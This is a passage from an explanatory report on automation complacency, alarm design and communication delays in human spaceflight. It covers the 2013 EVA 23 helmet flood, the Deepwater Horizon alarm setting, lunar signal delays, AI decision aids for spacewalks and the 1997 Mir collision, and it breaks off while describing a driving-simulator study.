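Experience could explain the difference. A licensed operator already understands the plant and may need only a glance to see what the automation is doing, while a student with an hour's practice has to work it out. Onnasch and colleagues found no sign that expertise changed the pattern, but only three of their experiments used experts, so they could easily have missed an effect.

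The type of automation may matter as much. Software that works through a written procedure follows steps the operator knows, which may free her to look at the rest of the plant. Schreckenghost and colleagues also automated procedures, in a simulated habitat, and found no significant loss of awareness either. Software that chooses a path for a robot arm gives its supervisor fewer familiar steps to follow.

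The two sides also measured different things. Only one of the five experiments that Jamieson and Skraaning listed, a study of air traffic controllers, tested how people performed after the automation broke down, and it found no effect. The nuclear results therefore give good reason to doubt that automation always lowers awareness, but they provide little evidence about whether it makes people perform worse after a breakdown.

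Finally, the ranking method counts any difference that is not statistically significant as a tie. Professionals are hard to recruit, so studies of them tend to be small, and small experiments often produce ties even if the automation has a real effect. The trade-off for breakdowns therefore has some support among students but has barely been tested among professionals. This evidence is too limited to tell designers that the trade-off always holds, or to assume that trained people are immune to it.

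### When not checking is reasonable

Moray (2003) objected that a missed failure does not prove anyone was complacent. Someone watching several displays must look away from each one some of the time, and she will miss some failures even if she divides her attention perfectly. To call her complacent, an investigator has to work out how often she should have checked each display and show that she checked less often.

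In Skitka's study, a gauge in the red zone returned to normal after ten seconds if nobody responded, so a person who glanced at it once a minute would miss about five out of six such events. Whether once a minute was too seldom depends on what else the person had to do.

A check is worth making when

probability of failure × loss that the check could avoid > cost of the check.

Suppose a check would avoid a loss of 1,000 if the automation had failed, and takes time and effort worth 0.5 in the same units. If the true probability of failure is 0.001, a check saves 1 on average, so the operator should make it. If she believes the probability is 0.0002, a check seems to save only 0.2, and she will skip it because her estimate is wrong, even though her reasoning is sound.

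An operator who misjudges how often an automated system fails may not learn the true rate from experience. If the probability of failure is 0.001 per use and failures are independent, she has a 37 per cent chance of seeing none in 1,000 uses. If it is 0.0002, the chance is 82 per cent. A clean record over 1,000 uses is therefore only weak evidence for the lower figure, although checking is justified only at the higher one.

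Even an operator with the right number may have good reason not to check. If the display is so poor that a check catches only four failures in ten, the avoidable loss falls to 400 and the average benefit of checking is 0.4, which is less than the burden of checking. That burden also changes from moment to moment, because looking at one display means neglecting another. This could explain why people in the 1993 experiment caught failures so well when they had nothing else to do.

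Moray's objection works less well for Skitka's students. They estimated that the aid's instructions were wrong about 18 per cent of the time, so following one without looking at the gauges made sense only if the effort of looking outweighed an 18 per cent chance of a mistake. They made those estimates after the task and may have trusted the aid more during it, but at least some of them were probably checking too little by their own standards.

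The effort of checking and the harm from a missed failure may also fall on different people. If the crewmate in the habitat gives too little weight to the danger to the astronaut outside, she will check the rover too rarely, even if she knows exactly how often it fails.

### Busy and tired operators

People often accept help from automation when they have little attention to spare for checking it. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) tested 17 US Army aviators on a simulator that gave them four tasks at once. The aviators could hand any task to the automation whenever they liked, and a prompt suggested doing so if their performance fell too low. They completed four trials of about five minutes each, two with automation that was 70 per cent reliable and two with automation that was 90 per cent reliable.

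The aviators used the automation about equally at both levels, although it failed three times as often at the lower one. Their stated trust did not predict how much they used it either. Their use depended on the task. They chose to hand over resource management in 59 of 68 cases and target tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24. They also accepted more prompts when their workload was high.

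Using the automation improved the aviators' scores but did not make the work feel easier. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators were still monitoring it and so had not become complacent. Five minutes may also have been too short for them to notice the difference in reliability. The study recorded when they used the automation but not whether they checked it, so it cannot show that busy aviators missed more errors. The prompts also appeared when performance was already slipping, so the aviators had a good reason to accept help.

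Tiredness may have a similar effect. A Texas A&M Engineering article quotes Ranjana Mehta, who directs a laboratory there, as saying that tired people "let their guards down" and trust automation more than they should. The article gives no figures for this, but it describes an experiment in which her laboratory recorded people's brain activity while they worked with a robot on a manufacturing task. When the robot made faulty movements, people trusted it less, and activity increased in brain areas including those for vision and movement. The researchers took this increase as a sign of greater workload and closer attention. If noticing a fault takes that kind of effort, a tired person will probably do it less well.

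A spacewalk can last nearly seven hours. By the final movement of the robot arm, the crew are tired and have probably watched every earlier movement go as planned.

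## How crews read warnings and sensor failures

Engineers fit alarms so that people do not have to watch every reading, but someone must still decide whether to believe each alarm. A long run of harmless alarms can make a crew as complacent as a long run of good performance.

### Where to set an alarm

A spacesuit's carbon dioxide alarm sounds when the reading passes a set threshold. A faulty sensor can also raise the reading, so no threshold separates every dangerous moment from every safe one. Engineers can lower the threshold to catch more real dangers (*hits*), but the alarm will then sound more often when nothing is wrong (*false alarms*). Raising it has the opposite effect and causes more *misses*, in which the danger is real but the alarm doesn't sound. To reduce both false alarms and misses at once, engineers need a better sensor or a second source of information.

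How far a crew should believe an alarm depends on three numbers. The hit rate is the share of dangerous moments when the alarm sounds, the false-alarm rate is the share of safe moments when it sounds, and the base rate is the share of all moments that are dangerous.

probability that an alarm is true = (hit rate × base rate) / (hit rate × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

Suppose a danger is present in one check out of 1,000, and the alarm has a hit rate of 0.99 and a false-alarm rate of 0.01. In 100,000 checks there are 100 real dangers, and the alarm detects 99 of them. It also sounds in 999 of the 99,900 safe checks, so only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, about 9 per cent, are true.

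| Base rate | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Chance that an alarm is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 9% |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.01 | 9% |
| 0.001 | 0.99 | 0.001 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 50% |

Making an alarm catch every real danger barely changes the chance that a given warning is real, but cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth raises that chance to about 50 per cent. Using the same alarm where the danger is ten times as common has the same effect. A crew should therefore believe an alarm more readily during a dangerous phase of the work, even though it sounds the same as on a quiet day.

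An alarm that is usually false may still deserve a response, because ignoring a real danger can do far more harm than responding needlessly. But crews also judge an alarm by their own experience. When 9 per cent of alarms are true, there is about a 39 per cent chance that the first ten are all false, so a crew could easily decide that the alarm is useless before hearing a true one.

### Acting on an alarm and trusting its silence

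Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual Issues in the Study of Dynamic Hazard Warnings*, distinguished two ways of depending on an alarm. *Compliance* is acting when the alarm sounds, and *reliance*, which has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere, is not acting when it is silent. An astronaut complies if she turns back at a warning, and she relies on the alarm if she stops checking her gauges because it is quiet.

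In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2007), 32 students did a tracking task while an imperfect aid helped them monitor a system. False alarms affected both compliance and reliance, although one might expect them to reduce only compliance. Misses appeared to affect only reliance, and they hurt overall performance less than false alarms did. Perhaps someone who has heard many false alarms decides that the whole device is poor and starts checking the gauges even when it is silent.

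*The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023) reports that other studies have found false alarms much more harmful than misses. In its own experiments, people inspected products with help from an AI system, and adding explanations to the AI's output did not lead them to accept more of its false alarms. The researchers think this is probably because the products had to match a clear standard and had no harmless marks that looked like faults, so false alarms were easy to dismiss. Misses were harder to catch. In one experiment, people whose AI gave no explanations overlooked 43.1 per cent of the faults it had missed.

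Professionals who can check an alarm quickly may cope well with false ones. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens and colleagues, 2009) examined 495 alerts of possible collisions at five American control centres. About 45 per cent were false, but the study found no sign that controllers at the centres with more false alerts ignored true ones or responded to them late. Controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded, because they could see the conflict developing on their screens. By contrast, the crew and controllers of a spacewalk in July 2013 had no display that could show where the water in a helmet was coming from.

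### The drink bag

On 9 July 2013, after the astronauts Chris Cassidy and Luca Parmitano finished a spacewalk, the crew found between half a litre and a litre of water in Parmitano's helmet. NASA's *International Space Station (ISS) EVA Suit Water Intrusion* (2013), the report of the board that investigated the next spacewalk, describes why they attributed it to his drink bag. The bag, which held about a litre, was empty. Cassidy had seen no water when the two men were face to face at the airlock, so the water had apparently leaked while the airlock was filling with air. Parmitano had been leaning forward at the time and could have squeezed the bag with his chest and opened its valve with his chin.

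A leak from the drink bag was a reasonable guess, but nobody checked it properly. Some people on the ground heard Parmitano say that he "didn't drink at all", while others heard that he "didn't drink it all". The second version would have meant that the bag had much less water left to leak. Nobody established whether the water was cold, although several team members said later that cold water would have ruled out the bag. The controllers were changing shifts, and they had a week to prepare for another spacewalk. They told the crew to use a new bag.

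Many people who worked on spacewalks believed drink bags leaked. The board found no record of a bag leaking more than droplets during a spacewalk. When the crew later tested Parmitano's bag, it did not leak.

### Twenty-three minutes

Cassidy and Parmitano went out again on 16 July for a spacewalk NASA calls EVA 23. The main events come from the board's timeline.

| Time (GMT) | Event |
|---|---|
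| 11:57 | The spacewalk begins. |
| 12:35 | The carbon dioxide sensor in Parmitano's suit goes off the top of its scale. |
| 12:41 | He reports a lot of water on the back of his head and doubts that it came from his drink bag. |
| 12:44 | A flight controller suggests to a colleague that it may be coming from the helmet's air vent. |
| 12:46 | Parmitano, asked for the source, guesses that it is the bag after all. |
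| 12:51 | He says that the bag is not the source and that the water is increasing. The officer in charge of the spacewalk asks her support team whether to end it. |
| 12:53 | Cassidy looks into the helmet and estimates that it holds half a litre. |
| 12:54 | The flight director and the spacewalk officer still think the bag, now empty, is the likely source. |
| 13:05 | Mission Control orders Parmitano back to the airlock. |
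| 13:09 | The station passes into darkness. |
| 13:26 | The crew close the airlock hatch. |
| 13:38 | Parmitano's helmet comes off. |

The order came 24 minutes after his first report by these rounded times, although the board's text gives roughly 23. NASA's *10 Years Ago*, a later account of the incident, puts the two events at 44 and 67 minutes into the spacewalk, also 23 minutes apart.

The controller who mentioned the air vent at 12:44 was right about where the water was entering, but the team kept suspecting the drink bag. At 12:52 Parmitano drank what was left in it. Two minutes later, the empty bag seemed to support the idea that it had leaked, even though he had just emptied it himself.

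The mistake mattered because a drink bag can release only about a litre, while the actual source, the suit's backpack, could have supplied more than four. Debris had blocked the holes of a drum in the backpack's water separator, so water from the cooling system spilled into the ventilation system and came out behind Parmitano's head.

Mission Control sent Parmitano back alone because his tether and Cassidy's ran along different routes. As he turned, the water moved from the back of his head over his eyes, ears and nose. The sun set, and his radio began to fail. He felt his way along his tether and reached the airlock in about five minutes, but Cassidy still had to follow him in. The crew then had to let air in slowly, because a rapid pressure change could have burst the men's eardrums. The helmet came off almost an hour after Parmitano first reported water, and it held an estimated 1 to 1.5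 litres.

If Mission Control had ordered him back at 12:41, he would have had 28 minutes of daylight for a five-minute trip, with much less water in his helmet.

### A familiar sensor failure

The failed carbon dioxide sensor had given a warning six minutes before Parmitano reported any water. Sensors of this type are sensitive to moisture, and sweat or condensation had made them fail on earlier spacewalks. NASA's rules let an astronaut continue after such a failure while watching for symptoms, with a check from the ground every 30 minutes. Controllers briefly considered whether Parmitano was working hard or had a used carbon dioxide filter in his suit, then decided that ordinary moisture had caused the failure.

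The earlier failures had almost always come near the end of a long spacewalk. Parmitano's sensor failed after 38 minutes. Some of the ground team noticed that this was unusually early, but nobody connected it with a large leak until much later.

Some invented figures show how much the timing could matter. Suppose harmless moisture makes the sensor fail on one spacewalk in ten, but in the first 40 minutes on only one in 1,000, and that a serious leak occurs on one spacewalk in 1,000 and always makes the sensor fail early. Controllers who know only that the sensor has failed should put the chance of a serious leak at about 1 per cent, but at about 50 per cent if they also know it failed in the first 40 minutes.

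The failure set off a false carbon dioxide alarm, but it also indicated water in the ventilation system. A controller who checked only whether the carbon dioxide level was dangerous could correctly conclude that it wasn't and still miss the water.

NASA's board called this *normalisation of deviance*, in which people come to accept an abnormal event as normal because it has not yet hurt anyone. The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the phrase in her study of the *Challenger* disaster. NASA staff had come to accept small amounts of water in the spacesuits, as well as the sensor failures. They knew one suit as the "wet" one. In August 2010, that suit had a golf-ball-sized blob of water in its helmet and a failed carbon dioxide sensor.

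These episodes were evidence that a little moisture did no harm, but not that a large leak would be harmless or impossible.

On EVA 23, the separator failed mechanically, and people explained away a sensor reading because similar ones had been harmless. No autonomous system made a wrong decision. Someone supervising a rover could likewise dismiss a brief error in its position, but EVA 23 cannot show how often that happens. The board also knew the outcome when it reviewed the sensor failure. Controllers see many small anomalies that prove harmless, and one near-disaster does not establish how many are worth stopping for.

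### What the board blamed

The board found three direct causes. NASA went ahead with EVA 23 without recognising the fault from the week before, a large quantity of water entered the helmet, and nobody ended the spacewalk as soon as Parmitano reported it. Behind these it found five root causes:

- The station programme wanted astronauts to spend as much time as possible on research, so staff assumed that it would refuse them crew time to investigate a fault.
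- People believed that drink bags leaked.
- Flight controllers saw a formal investigation of an anomaly as slow and expensive, and were reluctant to start one.
- Nobody had applied what NASA knew about water in weightlessness to the suit's ventilation system.
- Staff had come to regard small amounts of water in a helmet as normal.

The fourth cause helps explain why the danger surprised so many experts. In tests on the ground, a large amount of water stalled the suit's fan, so engineers expected the same in orbit. They later explained that in weightlessness the water had clung to the walls of the fan's housing and passed through, and the board agreed. NASA's failure analysis listed eight ways for water to get into the ventilation system, but gave a fogged helmet as the likely result and did not mention that an astronaut could inhale the water.

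The board counted the delay in ending the spacewalk as a cause of the incident, but also concluded that the ground team had "performed admirably" given what it knew. Both findings can be true if the main fault was in what NASA had taught the team to expect. Better training alone might not have been enough, though, because the board also found that fear of a long investigation had discouraged questions after the first leak.

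It made 49 recommendations. Several concerned warnings directly:

- Document and investigate every case of free water in a suit.
- Revise the hazard reports to include asphyxiation.
- Look for a carbon dioxide sensor that moisture does not upset.
- Send suit data to the ground faster than once every two minutes.

NASA later added an absorbent pad and a snorkel to the suit, and changed astronauts' routes so that one can reach the other in an emergency.

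### The alarm on the Deepwater Horizon

People can also respond to false alarms by disabling part of the alarm system. On 20 April 2010, gas from an oil well exploded on the drilling rig *Deepwater Horizon* in the Gulf of Mexico and killed 11 people. Mike Williams, the rig's chief electronics technician, told the federal investigation that the general alarm had been set to "inhibited". Gas detectors still reported to the control panels, but the alarm did not automatically sound throughout the rig. Williams said this was to avoid waking people at night for false alarms. The US Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation* (2011) criticised the bypassing of gas alarms and automatic shutdown systems on the rig.

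Transocean, the rig's owner, defended the setting by saying it let the bridge crew judge whether a local alarm was serious enough to wake everyone. That argument is reasonable, because a rig has hundreds of detectors, and if each one could sound the general alarm, people would probably start sleeping through it.

But the setting meant that, with very little time available, someone on the bridge had to read the panel, believe it and press a button before most of the crew could learn of the danger. It is uncertain whether an automatic alarm would have saved anyone, because the explosion came within minutes of the well starting to spill onto the rig.

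During EVA 23, the controllers received the warning but misread it, though they could still have changed their minds as new evidence arrived. The inhibited setting on the rig could keep a warning from most of the people in danger, leaving a worker asleep in a cabin without any warning to interpret.

### Grading alarms and showing the evidence

A rig could send a single detector's report to the bridge and sound the general alarm automatically only when two detectors report gas. With the figures used earlier, one detector's alarm is true 9 per cent of the time. If two such detectors make their errors independently, an alarm from both is true about 91 per cent of the time, and the general alarm would still sound for 98 per cent of real leaks. The gain would be smaller in practice, because the same fumes or fault may set off both detectors.

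This is a simple *graded alarm*, whose levels show how likely or serious the danger is. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) tested the idea in *Likelihood Alarm Displays*. Participants did a tracking task while deciding whether a set of numbers contained a signal, and a colour or a spoken message told them how likely a signal was. They found that these alarms could help people divide their attention between tasks and did not necessarily add to their mental load.

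However, grading alarms can lead people to ignore the lower level. Suppose designers split the 1,098 alarms from the first example into 129 "warnings", of which 80 are true, and 969 "cautions", of which 19 are true. Warnings are then right 62 per cent of the time and cautions only 2 per cent. People will have good reason to respond quickly to warnings, but if they learn to ignore cautions, they will miss 19 of the 99 dangers that the system detected. Cautions therefore need their own response that takes little effort, such as looking at a second instrument.

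An alarm can also show the evidence behind it. For Parmitano's suit, a display might have listed the time of the sensor failure beside the times of all the earlier ones, which would have made the failure at 38 minutes stand out. Such a display helps only if its designers include the right comparison. On EVA 23, a display of carbon dioxide readings alone would have kept attention on carbon dioxide. A display can also mislead, because marking a doubtful spot may persuade someone that it is a fault, and leaving it unmarked may reassure her that it is not.

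### Returning before diagnosing

For 23 minutes the team tried to find out where the water was coming from before deciding what to do. A rule could reverse that order by requiring an astronaut with a large amount of unexplained water in his helmet to return to the airlock, leaving the diagnosis until he is inside. NASA had no such rule in July 2013. The checklist required astronauts to contact Mission Control if they found excessive water, but the controllers had no written instructions for what to do next. The board recommended that NASA write them.

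Such a rule also takes some pressure off the person who has to speak up. Parmitano was on his second spacewalk and did not want to end it over a false alarm. Under such a rule, he would only have had to report water, and nobody would have had to argue that it was dangerous.

The wording of the rule matters. If it had required the water to be increasing, it would not have applied until 12:51, ten minutes after the first report but still 14 minutes before the actual order. If it applied to every droplet, astronauts would abandon many spacewalks because of sweat, and controllers would soon start making exceptions.

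A return-first rule also assumes that returning is safer than staying. That was true for Parmitano, who could reach the airlock by himself, but it is less clear for someone on the end of a robot arm that may have failed. The rule must also specify the kind of return. On EVA 23, the controllers discussed an emergency repressurisation of the airlock without fully knowing what it would do to the astronauts' bodies. The board thought the controllers were right to choose the slower method, and recommended that they learn about the effects in training.

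## How long a person has to take over

During the helmet flood of July 2013, messages between the station and Mission Control arrived almost at once. Diagnosis used up most of the 23 minutes before the order to return. When controllers are farther away, or the danger develops faster, other steps can use up the time instead. A person can prevent harm only if

information delay + noticing + diagnosis + decision + command delay + machine's response < time to harm.

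Information delay is the time information takes to reach the person, and command delay is the time the person's command takes to reach the machine. The machine's response includes the time it needs to slow down. Shortening one step helps little if another takes most of the time, as in 2013, when a faster radio link would have saved almost no time.

### How far an arm travels before it brakes

Suppose a robot arm is moving towards a structure at 5 centimetres per second, and its operator needs two seconds to notice, decide and press a stop button. Before the arm starts to brake, it travels

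speed × (delay in both directions + reaction time).

| Link between operator and arm | Total delay | Distance before braking |
|---|---|---|
| Both in the same vehicle | 0.1 seconds | about 10 cm |
| Three seconds there and back | 3 seconds | 25 cm |
| Ten seconds each way | 20 seconds | 110 cm |

When the operator is in the same vehicle as the arm, reaction time accounts for nearly all of the 10 centimetres it travels, so a more alert operator would shorten that distance considerably. With a signal delay of ten seconds each way, the arm would still travel a metre even if the operator reacted instantly.

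A remote stop button can't prevent a collision if the distance the arm travels before the stop command arrives, plus its braking distance, exceeds the gap between the arm and whatever it might hit. If the gap is 50 centimetres, an operator with a three-second delay has 25 centimetres left for braking. With a delay of ten seconds each way, the arm hits the structure just as the first picture of the fault reaches the operator. The button could still prevent a later movement, but it can't protect against that collision.

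Slowing the arm helps, which is one reason NASA lowers its top speed for Ground M1. To cover no more than 50 centimetres in 22 seconds, the arm would have to stay below 2.3 centimetres per second, and move even more slowly to leave room for braking. But controllers can't slow the rise of water in a helmet.

The button cannot stop a movement that ends before the operator sees it start. Moving a rider 30 centimetres at 5 centimetres per second takes six seconds. An operator who sees events ten seconds late would see the movement start four seconds after it had ended, so the protection has to come from checks before the command and from limits on the machine itself.

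### Three seconds or fourteen?

NASA papers give very different communication delays for the Moon. *Review of Advanced Informatics and Display Systems for Extravehicular Activity Operations*, by Elston, Keller and colleagues, puts the average for the Apollo missions at about 1.25 seconds one way. For the lunar south pole, where the Artemis programme plans to land astronauts, it gives 5 to 14 seconds one way, with periods of no contact.

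The two figures for the Moon differ because they include different delays. The smaller figure is *light time*, the time a radio signal takes to cross the distance at the speed of light. The larger one also includes *network delay*, the time added by the equipment that handles the signal.

The words "one way" also appear to be a mistake. Elston and colleagues took the range from *Effects of Communication Delay on Human Spaceflight Missions* (Parisi, Panontin and colleagues, 2023), which gives 5 to 14 seconds for the *round trip*. That paper compares the delay with three seconds on Apollo and attributes the increase to the Deep Space Network, NASA's system of antennas for distant spacecraft. *The Impact of Delayed Communication on NASA's Human-Systems Operations* (Parisi, McTigue and colleagues, 2024) gives 4 to 14 seconds, also for the round trip.

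Anyone designing a stop button needs to know whether a delay of 5 to 14 seconds is for the round trip or for each direction. The hypothetical arm would travel 35 to 80 centimetres before braking in the first case and 60 to 150 centimetres in the second.

A faster network could bring the lunar round trip close to 2.5 seconds, but no lower. It would help less with Mars, because light alone can take about 22 minutes each way. When the Sun comes between Earth and Mars, it blocks all communication for nearly two weeks.

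### Moving authority to the crew

In their 2023 paper, Parisi and colleagues took real incidents from Apollo and the space station and imagined them with longer delays, to find out which of Mission Control's jobs would have to move to the crew.

| Round-trip delay | Who would do what |
|---|---|
| Near zero, as on the station | Controllers command most of the vehicle and can step in at once |
| About 3 seconds, as on Apollo | The crew do the piloting and other direct manual control |
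| 5 to 10 seconds | Controllers start to lose the ability to correct the crew's work as it happens |
| 1 to 5 minutes | The crew make some urgent decisions alone |
| About 10 minutes | The crew probably run the vehicle from moment to moment and respond to unexpected faults |

Everything beyond three seconds is an estimate, because no crewed mission has supplied data for it.

During Apollo 16, a controller noticed loose straps on an astronaut's tool harness and told the astronaut's partner to secure them before they snagged. If signals had taken 14 seconds to make the round trip, the warning could have come after the straps had caught. A snag would have been a small loss, but many small losses could add up over a long stay.

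Apollo 13 was a more dangerous case. After the spacecraft was damaged, controllers thought that one of its fuel cells had 18 minutes of power left. In that time the crew had to start up the lunar module and save their navigation data, which normally took about 20 minutes. Controllers shortened the procedure as they read it to the crew by radio, and the crew repeated the steps and asked questions. A short excerpt from this much longer conversation contains five questions or read-backs that needed an answer. Waiting for those five answers would take about 15 seconds with Apollo's delay and 70 seconds with a 14-second delay.

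A crew at Mars could not have had that conversation. Parisi and colleagues use the example of a 2013 fault, when a pump in one of the space station's cooling loops shut down. A flight controller immediately began restarting it, while others decided which equipment to switch off before it overheated. After half an hour they realised that the loop was still too cold. The investigation took 12 days of round-the-clock work, and astronauts eventually replaced the pump module on a spacewalk.

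On the way to Mars, four astronauts would first have to make sense of about 30 alarms. Two would restart the pump, one doing the steps and one checking them, while the other two decided what to switch off. Controllers would not want to send commands without knowing the vehicle's current state. They could still contribute to the 12-day investigation, because a 40-minute round-trip signal delay matters much less when the work takes days.

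Under the Artemis plan, a crewmate inside the vehicle takes over some of Mission Control's work during moonwalks. Elston and colleagues expect that person to track and change the timeline and to manage the suits' life-support systems. If an astronaut's oxygen is running low, the crewmate can call her back without waiting for Earth. Some researchers recommend that people on Earth think of their role as mission "support" instead of mission "control".

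Moving oversight from the ground to a crewmate removes the communication delay with Earth, but it may slow diagnosis. During the station's working day, more than 80 people on the ground are available to detect and solve problems, and they have records that the crew do not. One crewmate has to watch the clock, two suits and the route, and may have nobody to ask about a strange reading. The change is therefore most useful when the right response is already clear and only needs to happen quickly, and much less useful for a leak that nobody understands.

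### What the field tests have covered

NASA has rehearsed this way of working in simulated missions on Earth, known as analogue missions. In its Desert RATS field tests, which began in 1997, researchers found that crews of four worked better than crews of three, and that having at least one person inside helped the team keep track of events. In NEEMO, crews practised spacewalks underwater. In BASALT, crews explored lava fields while scientists advised them with communication delays like those between Earth and Mars.

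Elston and colleagues report that the crewmate inside was useful for relaying messages between Earth and the people outside. When messages were delayed, teams found speech unacceptable and preferred text, which stays on the screen until someone has time to read it.

These tests provide much less evidence about the Moon than about Mars. The 2024 review by Parisi and colleagues covered 32 sets of experimental results, 28 of which involved one-way delays of 30 seconds to 22 minutes. Three involved delays of under two seconds, and only one fell in the lunar range. It used a five-second delay between air traffic controllers and the pilots of uncrewed aircraft. The controllers found this less acceptable than a one-second delay, but their job was very different from guiding an astronaut.

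The reviewers also looked at 92 analogue missions and found only one, the simulated voyage Mars-500, with any delay in the lunar range. Its delays varied from 8 to 736 seconds, and nobody had published findings for the shortest ones. A later NASA count by Karasinski (2025) found 15 relevant studies of delay, but only two papers on delays below 15 seconds.

Results from Mars-like delays may not carry over to shorter ones. When messages take 20 minutes each way, everyone knows conversation is impossible and plans accordingly. People will probably try to carry on as usual if the delay is only ten seconds, and may give instructions for a situation that has already changed. JETT, the most complete rehearsal of an Artemis moonwalk so far, has not focused on how delay should change people's roles.

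Research on the longest delays also has a gap. The four papers in the 2024 review that studied problem-solving under a Mars-like delay all set it at five minutes one way, less than a quarter of the maximum for Mars.

### What AI aids have and have not shown

Software could make up for some of the expertise that a small crew lacks. Since November 2022, flight controllers have used a program called Maestro during station spacewalks to compare the planned timeline with the actual one and rearrange the steps. SEXTANT, a route planner tested in BASALT, estimates how long a walk will take and whether astronauts can reach a proposed site.

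UC Davis' *AI-Enabled Decision Support for EVA Operations* describes a more ambitious system, RASAGE, that divides Mission Control's work among several AI agents. Each agent is a program that handles one role, such as planning or monitoring the spacesuit. The agents look up approved procedures and flight rules, and simulate the astronaut's body, the surroundings and the vehicle to check whether a plan is feasible. They link their advice to the documents it is based on.

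The developers tested this approach by reconstructing operations from Apollo 14, and they say it can replicate key functions of Mission Control. They also built EVA-Bench, a set of more than 600 tasks based on NASA spacewalks, to test the kind of general AI model such a system relies on. The models were good at retrieving procedures but much worse at planning several steps or handling something going wrong. UC Davis doesn't name the models, so newer ones may do better.

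Those weaknesses matter because retrieving a procedure is the easier part of an emergency. The Apollo 13 controllers had the normal start-up procedure, but it took too long, so they had to decide which steps the crew could safely skip.

A reconstruction is also a limited test. On Apollo 14, the astronauts lost their bearings on a tiring walk and gave up trying to reach the rim of Cone Crater. Software can recommend turning back at the right moment in a replay of that walk, but the replay can't show whether a crew would misunderstand the advice, argue with it or ignore it. UC Davis describes no trial in which a crew used the system, so its claims of safer spacewalks and lower mental workload are so far unproven.

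Such a trial should also measure how long people take to check the advice. If an aid answers in two seconds and a crewmate needs 40 more to decide whether to believe it, the whole process takes 42 seconds. The aid's predictions will also have errors. Apollo astronauts often exerted themselves more than planners had predicted, which would make any forecast of how long their supplies would last less accurate.

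### When a moonwalking crew will need this

NASA (2026) plans to land astronauts on the Moon in 2028, on Artemis IV. Artemis III, planned for 2027, will stay in Earth orbit, where its crew will practise docking with test versions of the lunar landers. The crew will therefore not experience the communication delays of a lunar mission unless NASA adds them artificially.

People disagree about whether the spacesuits will be ready. NASA's Inspector General warned that Axiom Space, which makes them, might not demonstrate its lunar suit until 2031 if its delays match the average for recent spaceflight programmes. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG Raises More Questions About Readiness for Human Lunar Landings* also reports that NASA's Administrator, Jared Isaacman, replied that he was confident astronauts would wear Axiom suits in 2028. In July, Axiom Space (2026) said its suit was on track.

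NASA changed the plan in October and now wants Axiom to make a second, simpler "Sortie suit" for the first moonwalks, at roughly half the weight. The Inspector General's estimate predates the announcement and does not cover the new suit. A simpler suit should take less time to develop, but the company now has two to make. Geo News reports that outside experts still doubt the 2028 date.

### Docking by television

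No crew has yet had to take over under a delay of 5 to 14 seconds, but crews near Earth have had to take over when automation was missing or had failed. On 25 June 1997, an uncrewed Progress cargo ship hit the Russian space station Mir. The collision punctured the hull, sent the station into uncontrolled drift and nearly forced the crew to leave.

Progress ships normally used a Ukrainian system called Kurs to dock. According to NASA's *Mir-Progress Collision*, Russia could no longer afford Kurs and began switching to a manual system, TORU. Mir's commander, Vasily Tsibliev, was steering the Progress from inside the station.

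Science Notes' *Today In Science History*, a popular account, says that an earlier manual attempt had narrowly missed the station. Controllers suspected the radar that supplied position and speed, so they planned the next attempt with the radar off. That left Tsibliev with very little to steer by except the picture from a television camera on the Progress.

A picture is a poor way to judge speed from far off. If a ship is 400 metres away and approaching at 2 metres per second, the station grows in the picture by only about half a per cent each second. Yet a small misjudgement can be serious, because

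braking distance = speed² / (2 × deceleration).

Suppose the ship can reduce its speed by 1 centimetre per second every second. From 2 metres per second it needs 200 metres to stop, but from 3 it needs 450. A pilot 400 metres away who mistook 3 for 2 would think he had 200 metres to spare when he could no longer stop in time. (These are not the real speeds or braking power of the Progress.)

Ryumin (1997), in *Valery Ryumin's Comments at the STS-86 FRR*, put most of the blame on the commander, Tsibliev. He said that Tsibliev had braked late, had not cancelled the ship's sideways motion, and had continued the approach when it was coming in too fast at 400 metres. He also admitted a mistake on the ground. Ryumin was a senior manager of the Russian programme, so he was not a neutral judge. Even if his account of the errors is correct, it does not explain why a trained commander made them. Tsibliev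 had authority, a working control and almost no delay, but he may have had too little distance left to respond by the time a television picture made the danger obvious.

The recovery went better, although the crew had even cruder information. The collision left Mir spinning, with its solar panels turned away from the Sun and its computer out of action. According to NASA's *Progress Collision*, the American astronaut Michael Foale estimated the rate of spin by holding his thumb up against the stars at a window. He and his crewmate Aleksandr Lazutkin radioed the estimate to Moscow, and controllers fired Mir's engines to stop the spin. The correction was imperfect but good enough, and the crew could have measured again if it had failed.

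### Recovering Starliner's thrusters

In June 2024, Boeing's Starliner was carrying two astronauts to the space station on its first crewed flight. The spacecraft was supposed to dock by itself, but five of its thrusters failed during the approach. The Space Review, quoting NASA's investigation, reports that Starliner could no longer move forward towards the station and had less control over where it pointed. It could not dock until some of the thrusters worked again.

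Switching from automatic to manual flying could not have solved this by itself, because the pilot would still have lacked thrust from the failed thrusters. Controllers and crew worked together to recover the spacecraft, according to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026). They got four of the five failed thrusters back, and Starliner docked.

NASA later classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, because of the loss of control and the cost of the damage. Nobody was hurt. The recovery is good evidence that a crew and a ground team can restore a failing spacecraft together, but it doesn't make the failure acceptable, and one success is little help in estimating the odds of another.

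Tsibliev had working thrusters but too little information, while Starliner's team had to restore thrusters but had a nearly instant link to the specialists. The type of failure probably also helped, since losing the ability to move forward is less urgent than losing the ability to brake. Near the Moon, controllers could still help restore thrusters if the spacecraft could hold a safe position while each command and its result travelled between them, but near Mars the crew would have to do this alone.

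### Warnings in a simulated car

Takeovers are cheaper to study in driving. *The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes* (Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues, 2026) analysed 50 people who each completed four simulator drives of about five minutes. The automated car normally stayed more than seven seconds behind the vehicle in front, but at some point in each drive it began following at 3.5 seconds without announcing the change. On two of the drives, once a collision was less than five seconds away, a message told the person to brake.

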